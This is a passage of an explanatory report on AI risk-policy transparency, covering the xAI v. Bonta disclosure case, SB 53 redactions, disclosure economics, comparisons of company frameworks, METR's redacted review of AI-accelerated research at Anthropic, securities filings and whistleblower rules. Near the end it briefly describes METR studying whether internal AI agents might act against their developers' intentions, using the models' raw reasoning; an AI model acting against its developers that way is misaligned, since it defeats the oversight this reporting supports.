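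Bernal chose intermediate scrutiny. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his order at length. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. A customer might want to know, for instance, whether a developer trained its model on certain medical data. He found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning under this test but had not shown that it was likely to. Later evidence could still show that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that the state is demanding more than it needs. He also rejected the vagueness claim for now, since the list of twelve topics tells developers what to include.

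xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November. xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources would show rivals what data to collect. California replied that the company still had not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November. Bernal has paused the rest of the case, and developers must still publish their summaries in the meantime.

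A ruling for xAI could affect risk policies too. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad decision on the speech claim could endanger SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, while a decision on property or vagueness would threaten them less. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a group that filed a brief supporting California, thought the state would probably win, but he worried that repeated challenges could suspend disclosure laws unpredictably while AI advances. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, also filed a brief, and it favours a more relaxed test for transparency laws (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

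### How a risk policy differs from a list of training data

A company would find it harder to claim trade secrecy for a risk policy than for a list of data sources. A competitor that learned where xAI got its data could license the same material, but knowing who approves a release at xAI would not help it build a better model. SB 53 also lets companies redact trade secrets, and AB 2013 has no such provision. Sokhansanj argues that this makes a property claim against SB 53 less likely to succeed.

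A risk policy may, however, be the easier document to defend from disclosure on compelled-speech grounds. On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws that business groups had challenged. It let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It blocked requirements to estimate emissions by suppliers and customers and to publish reports on the financial risks climate change poses to the company.

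Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court applied intermediate scrutiny to a company's own emissions figures but strict scrutiny to the climate-risk reports. Those reports would require companies to predict uncertain events and make value judgments on a politically contested subject. The decision is preliminary, but later panels of the same court normally have to follow its reasoning.

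A summary of training data is closer to an emissions figure, because it describes what the company has already done. Writing a risk policy takes much more judgment, because a company has to predict what its models might be able to do and decide how much danger is acceptable. At the hearing on the climate-risk law, one judge asked how a company could describe its governance and risk management without making evaluative judgments, according to JD Supra's *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument*. A developer could ask the same about several matters that SB 53 requires it to address.

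California would have good answers to a legal challenge. A risk policy concerns the developer's own products and conduct, and preventing mass deaths is a more urgent interest than informing investors. The judges suggested voluntary reporting as an alternative to the climate-risk law, but governments have tried that for AI, and eight of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments produced no qualifying policy. A developer might propose confidential filing instead, but that would inform officials and not the public.

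Even if a court accepted the speech argument, the company would gain only a right to stay silent, and it would still need a reason to use it. xAI has published a risk policy even while fighting the training-data law.

### Security against theft and misuse

Developers often withhold details that could help thieves or attackers, and governments withhold such details about their own tests. Unlike trade secrecy, this protects other people as well as the company.

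Companies can disclose a dangerous finding while withholding some of its details. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the US government's post-quantum standards, newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers, do not have these weaknesses. They did not name the algorithms, explain how the researchers found the weaknesses or give exact dates.

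A bank or a hospital can act on the public part alone, because it can move to the new standards without knowing which older algorithm is weak. Both companies plan to make that move by the middle of 2027. An attacker learns less than they would from full disclosure, though knowing that a weakness exists somewhat encourages them to look for it.

Because the companies keep the rest secret, outsiders cannot check their assurance that there is no immediate threat to the public, and official warnings were hard to reconcile. On 2 December the NSA described the discoveries as "a significant threat", while three agencies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if the danger is serious but some way off. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the companies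 also left open whether the weaknesses affect the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures. The currency rose by about 3% and lost the gain the same afternoon.

How long such secrecy should last depends on the information. If the weaknesses affect encryption, spies could use them to read messages they have already recorded, so publishing the method might do harm even after everyone has switched to new encryption. A company can usually disclose information about its own defences sooner, because describing a gap in its monitoring is less dangerous once it has fixed the gap. But the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that adversaries could make similar discoveries, so secrecy may only delay them.

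Companies could do the same with findings under their risk policies, for instance by announcing that a model had crossed a threshold while keeping the test questions secret.

Cryptographers have long preferred systems that stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about how they work except the secret key. The companies appealed to this tradition when they wrote that systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". If a company's defences would fail once people knew their general outline, the company should fix them. But some specific details need to stay secret. For example, fake weights planted to catch a thief work only if the thief doesn't know where they are.

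### Legal liability for stated promises

A company that publishes a precise promise makes it easier for others to prove that it broke it. Suppose a developer is choosing between two sentences for its policy:

- "We will complete all our biological tests on the final version of a model before release."
- "We assess biological risks at appropriate points in development."

If a developer promises to finish every test before releasing a model but leaves one unfinished, an employee with access to the test log could prove that it broke the promise. If the developer promises only "appropriate" testing, it could defend itself against almost any complaint by arguing over what "appropriate" means. A cautious lawyer would prefer the second promise, although readers learn almost nothing from it.

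SB 53 adds to this incentive to be vague, because it penalises large developers for breaking their own frameworks and for making materially false statements. Vagueness can also protect companies under other laws. American courts often dismiss claims over broad, optimistic statements, known as puffery, because no reasonable customer or investor would rely on them.

Legal reasons for withholding apply more to commitments, deadlines and numerical limits than to technical details. Companies seldom cite these reasons in public, because admitting that a promise is vague for legal reasons would invite the criticism the wording is meant to avoid.

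There is little evidence that concern about legal exposure has made AI risk policies vaguer. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 and gave up liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them, so companies evidently care about legal exposure. They have reason to, since online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies in November 2026 to stop them from developing new models, citing "catastrophic" risks (ABC News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). But neither the lobbying nor the lawsuit shows that a company rewrote a policy to make it harder to enforce.

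In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI admitted that a rule was ambiguous and defended itself using the reading that favoured it. Unclear wording can therefore be useful in a legal dispute, but the case doesn't show that OpenAI chose the wording for that purpose.

Anthropic's decision to keep a separate framework for SB 53 also fits the theory, because it leaves the promises in its voluntary policy largely outside the law. But the arrangement could also encourage candour, since the company can make ambitious voluntary promises without risking a penalty each time it falls short.

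A better test would compare companies' wording before and after January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, or examine drafts to see what lawyers removed. No such study appears to be public. Even with one, it would be hard to separate the law's effect from companies' growing awareness that some early promises were difficult to keep.

SB 53's penalties are small, so companies may worry more about private lawsuits and investigations. If liability makes policies vaguer, legislators can respond without letting companies withhold their policies. They can require detail, as New York has, or extend SB 53's good-faith exception for false statements to companies that make a serious effort to meet an ambitious target but miss it and promptly disclose the failure.

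### Bargaining with regulators

A company in talks with a regulator may want to hide which safeguards it could afford, how it would respond to a stricter rule and what it would accept in return for support. Publishing a demanding practice can weaken its position, because officials can cite the practice as proof of feasibility and then require it. Economists call this a ratchet effect, in which good performance in one period leads to a higher target in the next.

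California turned parts of the industry's voluntary commitments into legal duties. But a company that already takes an expensive precaution can benefit from such a law, because its competitors then have to pay for the precaution too. Bargaining can therefore be a reason to publish a risk policy.

Companies do not cite bargaining as a reason for redactions, and there is little evidence of how often it affects what they redact. Winshell's report shows that the industry bargained over the content of SB 53, which is different from hiding a policy to gain an advantage. The cryptography statement is more direct evidence that governments influence what companies disclose. The two companies wrote that they had consulted US officials closely "on what to disclose and when". They presented this as responsible handling of a security risk, and nothing in the statement suggests a bargain.

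Officials sometimes learn more in private. A developer might tell a regulator about an embarrassing near miss if the conversation will stay confidential. That is a reason to keep the conversation, or a filing based on it, confidential, but not to hide the rules the company follows. The regulator can learn those rules without the company being unusually frank, and the public has an interest in knowing what officials have accepted.

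### Reputation

A company may want to withhold information that could make it look bad, such as failed tests, missed deadlines, disagreements among its experts, or a policy weaker than a competitor's. SB 53 does not allow redactions to avoid embarrassment, so the company would have to claim that the information was a trade secret or a security matter, and readers could not easily tell whether that was true.

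Publishing a risk policy can damage a company's reputation more than not publishing one. The Midas Project could make its complaint about OpenAI, and critics could fault Anthropic for weakening its policy, only because both companies had published their policies. Companies that have never published a policy have avoided both kinds of criticism, though watchdogs do complain about the missing documents.

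A company may reasonably worry that people will misread a result. A model that succeeds in one out of ten simulated attacks could sound far more dangerous in a headline than it is in practice. The company can address this by publishing the test conditions with the score, as the British and American testers did for Kimi K3. Withholding the result protects only the company and makes it harder for everyone else to judge the danger.

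### The economics of silence

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that readers should take silence as a bad sign when disclosure is free and truthful, because all but the worst companies then have a reason to disclose.

Suppose the quality of companies' risk policies is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each company knows the quality of its own policy and wants readers to rate it highly. If every company stayed silent, readers would assume the average, 0.5. Every company above 0.5 would then gain by publishing. Readers would realise that the companies still silent were all below 0.5 and lower their estimate for those companies to 0.25. Now the companies between 0.25 and 0.5 would gain by publishing too. The process continues until readers assume that any silent company has the worst possible policy.

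In 1983, Robert Verrecchia added a cost of publishing to this kind of model. The cost could represent a lost trade secret, a greater risk of theft or a lawsuit. A company of quality *q* gets *q* − *c* if it publishes, where *c* is the cost measured on the same scale as quality. If all companies below some threshold *t* stay silent, readers assume that each has the group's average quality, *t*/2.

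A company at the threshold does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so *t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*. At a cost of 0.2, the threshold is 0.4. A company at 0.5 gets 0.3 by publishing and 0.2 by staying silent, so it publishes. A company at 0.3 would get 0.1 by publishing, so it stays silent and gets 0.2.

| Cost of publishing | Companies that stay silent | Quality that readers assume if a company is silent |
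|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the very worst | 0 |
| 0.05 | Those below 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | Those below 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | All | 0.5 |

Silence is therefore weaker evidence of a bad policy when publication is costly. At a cost of 0.2, half of the silent companies have better policies than readers assume. But if removing a few sensitive passages cuts the cost from 0.2 to 0.05, the table shows that the share of companies that stay silent falls from 40% to 10%. A company that could cut its cost this way and still publishes nothing deserves more suspicion.

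Some companies without a published policy may have no frontier model to write one for, and the theory's assumptions fit AI companies badly in other ways.

The model's central assumption is that disclosures are truthful. An auditor can check a company's emissions figures, but much of a risk policy consists of promises about the future. A company with poor safeguards could publish an impressive policy and ignore it, and readers might not find out, so publication is weaker evidence of quality than the model implies. Illinois's audits should help by checking whether companies follow their policies.

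Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a company can hide bad news more easily if its audience thinks it may have no news at all. This fits AI companies well, because when a policy gives no pass mark for a test, readers often can't tell whether the company is hiding one or hasn't chosen one yet.

Most customers choose a model for its price and abilities, so they may not penalize a developer for withholding parts of its risk policy. People who might die in an attack planned with an AI model may never have been customers of its developer, so they can't respond by buying less. Investors and employees may care more about disclosure, but government pressure contributed a good deal to the twelve published policies, as did competition for a good reputation.

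Readers would also have to agree on what a good policy is. Soares would have rejected almost any policy that allowed a company to keep building stronger models, while other readers might prefer one that lets a company respond flexibly. And disclosure is riskier for some companies than for others. The developer of the most capable model may have the most dangerous details to protect, so it could have excellent safeguards and still publish less about them than a competitor with a weaker model.

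Because of these problems, market pressure alone is unlikely to make every policy public. SB 53 prevents large developers from withholding their policies entirely, but each still chooses how much to reveal. The law partly corrects for this by requiring developers to describe and justify their redactions, because a reader who knows that a missing passage contains test questions doesn't have to assume that it contains a failed test.

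### Redacting a passage or withholding the whole policy

A company that withholds its whole policy needs a reason that applies to every part of it, including the general commitments. Trade secrecy and security almost never apply that broadly. If a company removes the test questions, the design of the safeguards and the details of how it protects the model weights, readers can still learn which risks it watches for, when it would stop and who decides. The twelve companies with published policies have shown that this is practical.

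A company could argue that passages that are harmless alone become dangerous in combination. For example, the number of people with access to the weights, the type of building and the hours when staff are on duty might together help a thief plan a break-in. That is a reason to remove all three, but not to remove a promise to delay an unsafe release, which would not help the thief.

A company can more easily defend withholding an entire policy if the model itself is secret. A developer building a system only for a military agency might be unable to reveal that the system exists, and AB 2013 exempts defence systems available only to a federal body. The developer could still publish the policy for its commercial models. A company may also reasonably keep an early draft private while its staff debate it, but that reason no longer applies once managers adopt the policy and make decisions under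 it.

Liability, bargaining and reputation are reasons to withhold a whole policy. A company that publishes no promises cannot be seen to break one, give officials a precedent to use in negotiations, or compare badly with its competitors. These benefits go to the company, while the people exposed to its models cannot find out what it has promised to do. A developer can justify leaving details out of its security section by saying they could help a thief. If it withholds the whole policy, it also has to explain how publishing its other promises, such as testing a model before release, would harm anyone.

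## What published policies leave out and how outsiders check the rest

Companies that publish their AI risk policies still leave important questions open, such as which test result would stop a release and who could overrule a chief executive determined to go ahead. Three research teams have compared what companies publish and shown where the gaps are. Independent reviewers, stock-market filings and employees can give outsiders some of the missing information.

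### Three measurements of what companies publish

In its December 2025 comparison, METR checked twelve policies for nine elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting a release. Six policies contain all nine: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi. Cohere's contains only four. Only seven companies commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests, the element most often missing. Without that effort, a company could test a model carelessly, get a low score and conclude it was safe.

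All three policies in the first edition had capability thresholds, but three of the nine policies added since have none. METR recorded whether each policy contained nine elements, but did not grade their quality. Because METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, the elements reflect its own view of what a policy should contain.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) does grade quality. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in each area, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The panel included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Sneha Revanur, founder of Encode, which sponsored SB 53. The table shows each company's grades beside the number of elements in its policy.

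| Company | Policy elements present (of 9) | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Grade for safety framework alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | 9 | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | C | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | 9 | D | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| Z.ai | No policy | D | D- (0.88) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No policy | D- | D- (0.87) | D- |
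| xAI | 6 | D | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | No policy | D | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral AI | No policy | Not graded | F (0.33) | F |

Only Meta's overall grade rose between the two editions, while four companies' grades fell. The institute had added two indicators, on military use and on serious incidents, which may explain part of the change. The four companies with all nine elements got grades from B- to C- for their frameworks, so experts can find a policy mediocre even if it covers every expected topic.

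The third measurement covers openness in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) gives 13 companies a score out of 100 for what they disclose about their flagship models, including training data, risk mitigation and economic impact. IBM scored highest, with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for lowest, with 14. Stanford University (2025) describes three clusters of companies, with average scores of around 75, 35 and 15.

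The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers made the test harder when they changed their indicators for the first time since 2023, which explains part of the drop. Adding companies such as xAI may explain another part, but it can't explain lower scores at companies already in the index. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

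A high score for disclosure does not mean that a company is safe. A developer that admits it never tests for biological risks is more transparent than one that tests thoroughly in secret, but its models may well be more dangerous. IBM tops the transparency index but has no policy that METR counts as a framework for severe risks. Disclosure may also depend on who a company's customers are. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses got around five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing how they build their models.

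The safety index mixes openness with conduct. Companies get credit for answering the institute's survey and endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence, as well as for good results on safety benchmarks. The grade for safety frameworks is therefore a better guide to companies' risk policies than the overall score.

### The commonest gaps

Few policies contain numerical thresholds. METR found that xAI and Magic relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the others. Microsoft says in its policy that qualitative thresholds allow flexibility while the science is still developing. That is a fair point, but a flexible threshold also makes it easier for a company to decide that a model it wants to release has not crossed it.

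xAI set numerical thresholds, but the Future of Life Institute found that it had no procedure connecting a breach to decisions about release, so a model could exceed a threshold without any consequence.

Microsoft's and G42's policies differ in how much detail they give about the same danger. Microsoft sorts models into four levels according to how much they help someone make a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model is "medium" if it gives some help to a person with PhD-level training in making a known weapon. It is "high" if it gives meaningful help to someone with a more ordinary science education, or helps an expert make a new kind of weapon. It is "critical" if it makes a known weapon much easier for a person with little skill to make.

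G42's list of capabilities to monitor sets its biological threshold at the point where a model "could facilitate biological security threats, necessitating strict, proactive measures". That wording is so broad that a good textbook could arguably meet it. Elsewhere, G42's policy is clearer, describing a model that enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a weapon. Even Microsoft's policy does not define "meaningful", so two careful testers could put the same model at different levels, though they would at least be disagreeing about the same question. Both policies contain all nine of METR's elements, so a simple count would rate them equally.

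Many policies are also unclear about who makes the final decision. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a release without its executives' agreement. OpenAI's published policy, by contrast, lets its leaders override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and the institute wants OpenAI to remove that power.

According to the institute, by summer 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a dangerous limit. In December 2025, METR had counted all four among eight companies with conditions for halting development, so that count may already be too high.

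Internal use of new models is another gap. The institute urged OpenAI to assess a new model's risks before staff use it widely. Outsiders can test a released model against the company's claims, but they can't test one that only the company's staff can use, so access for independent reviewers is especially valuable there.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

The most detailed recent example of an outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up the development of better AI, which could leave governments and safety researchers less time to respond to each new model.

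The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On 15 October, Anthropic described the arrangement as "employee-like access" in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company supplied equipment and office space.

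The access had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covered only well-specified tasks, where a tester can clearly grade the answer. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

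The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how it modelled task difficulty, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4.

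METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but said this was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in training methods), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

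### The disagreement over Anthropic's August risk report

METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

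The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a model crosses the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if automation is a plausible cause. In its separate review of the risk report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

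Anthropic can fairly reply that its public sentence matched its best estimate, but someone who read only the public version would have thought the company was further from its threshold than its staff believed. A rule on marking redactions would not have helped, because Anthropic had summarised its position in a way that hid how close the call was, rather than blacking out a number.

The report does include some embarrassing information. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in the 186-page report that one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed. So the August wording doesn't show that Anthropic routinely hides bad news.

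METR had been more critical of the same chapter in the previous risk report, from February, finding that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, its framing and the lack of detail in its questions. Much of the other evidence was not public, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out, so an ordinary reader could have noticed some of these weaknesses but not judged how much they mattered.

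### What readers can conclude when the best evidence is missing

The public benchmark results alone suggest only that Anthropic's progress has probably sped up, by an amount between very little and almost threefold. To conclude more than that, readers have to trust METR's account of the evidence that isn't public, and METR wrote that they must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

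How much METR's conclusion should change a reader's mind depends on how reliable the reader thinks METR is. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that Anthropic's progress has sped up by at least half, and thinks METR would report such a speed-up 90% of the time if it were real and 30% of the time if it were not. METR's report should then raise the reader's estimate from 50% to 75%, since 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. A more sceptical reader who put those two figures at 70% and 50% should go from 50% to only about 58%. If the evidence were public, both readers could examine it, and their opinions of METR would matter much less.

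There are good reasons to trust METR's assessment. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, took no payment from Anthropic, and criticised the company publicly. It also had the right to disclose whether a finding depended on redacted material, so Anthropic could not secretly remove the evidence for an inconvenient conclusion.

There are also reasons for caution, most of which METR disclosed. One member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' abilities. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

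Without the hidden evidence, readers can still partly check the claim that progress has doubled against the benchmark scores. They have much less evidence for judging whether AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, or whether the acceleration will continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears directly on that last question.

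Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. He suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. If Congress kept that version confidential, elected officials could check METR's reasoning without giving the details to competitors.

The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) leaves out some of the uncertainty that METR published. It states that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, without giving the range of estimates or mentioning the restriction to well-specified tasks.

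Some outside reviews are less heavily redacted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. Except where noted in the report, they redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Evidence about misbehaving agents probably has less commercial value than evidence about how to do research faster.

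### Who pays the reviewers and who controls their access

Donations fund METR, and companies give it free access and tokens, which are credits for using their models. METR reported on its *Updates* page in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. It is therefore less dependent on developers' money than the auditors that companies will hire under Illinois's law. But it still relies on developers to give it access, and unlike those auditors, it has no legal right to that access.

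A company that grants access voluntarily can grant less than it promised. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms gave them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September.

Companies reasonably worry about security, because a reviewer that holds secrets from several developers is an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had obtained no sensitive information.

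### Stock-market filings

Companies also disclose risks when they offer shares to the public. In the US, a company must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator. The statement must describe the main risks of the investment. If it contains a materially false or misleading claim, investors who lose money can sue the company, usually without having to prove that it meant to deceive them.

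Cotra reports that in the first week of November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR published its assessment on 5 November. The next day Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the redacted evidence, argued that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. On 10 November Anthropic wrote in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

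Investors and the public therefore learned from a financial filing that a company had reached one of the most important thresholds in its AI risk policy. The timing suggests that METR's report may have influenced the change, but the filing alone doesn't prove it. Anthropic could also have revised its forecasts or taken new legal advice.

An SEC filing has two advantages over a policy on a company's website. Investors' losses in a large share offering could far exceed the $1 million maximum penalty under SB 53, so the company has a stronger financial reason to be accurate. The SEC also keeps the original filing and every amendment in a public database, so readers can see how the wording changed.

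But securities law protects investors, so it requires a company to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, which may not include a danger that mostly threatens other people. At a company as large as Alphabet, Google's parent, a problem with one AI model might not be important enough to mention. Private companies don't file an S-1 unless they are preparing to sell shares to the public.

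The company writes the filing and pays the lawyers and accountants who help prepare it. SEC staff can question the text and ask for changes, but they do not test AI models. Lawyers have reason to list every conceivable danger in cautious language, because a warning that something "may" happen protects the company if it does. The words "may imminently meet" were useful mainly because readers could look up the threshold in Anthropic's published policy.

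### Disclosures by employees

Employees can know things that no outside reviewer has asked about, such as a test that a manager cancelled or a draft more alarming than the published version. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report, even if it turns out to be wrong.

Large developers must also give these employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must give whoever files a report monthly updates on its investigation and response. It must normally share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, which makes it harder for a manager to suppress a complaint.

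An employee can sue if the company punishes them for a protected report. Once they show that the report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Employees can recover lawyers' fees if they win, but may have spent a lot of money and damaged their careers if they lose.

SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrow and may not cover an engineer who works on a model's coding ability and notices a danger outside their own job. California's general whistleblower law would protect that engineer if they told the authorities about a suspected violation of the law, but not necessarily if they reported a danger that involves no violation.

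Employees who believe a securities filing is misleading can also report it to the SEC, which pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. SB 53 offers no such reward, but the SEC pays only if the problem concerns investors.

Legal rights may also matter less than what employees see happen to colleagues who speak up. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company. The institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

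The public may learn very little from even a successful report under SB 53, because California's public records law does not cover it. The details would normally come out only if the Attorney General took the company to court. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, is more generous. It can protect someone who goes public if the authorities have failed to act in time or if the danger is imminent.
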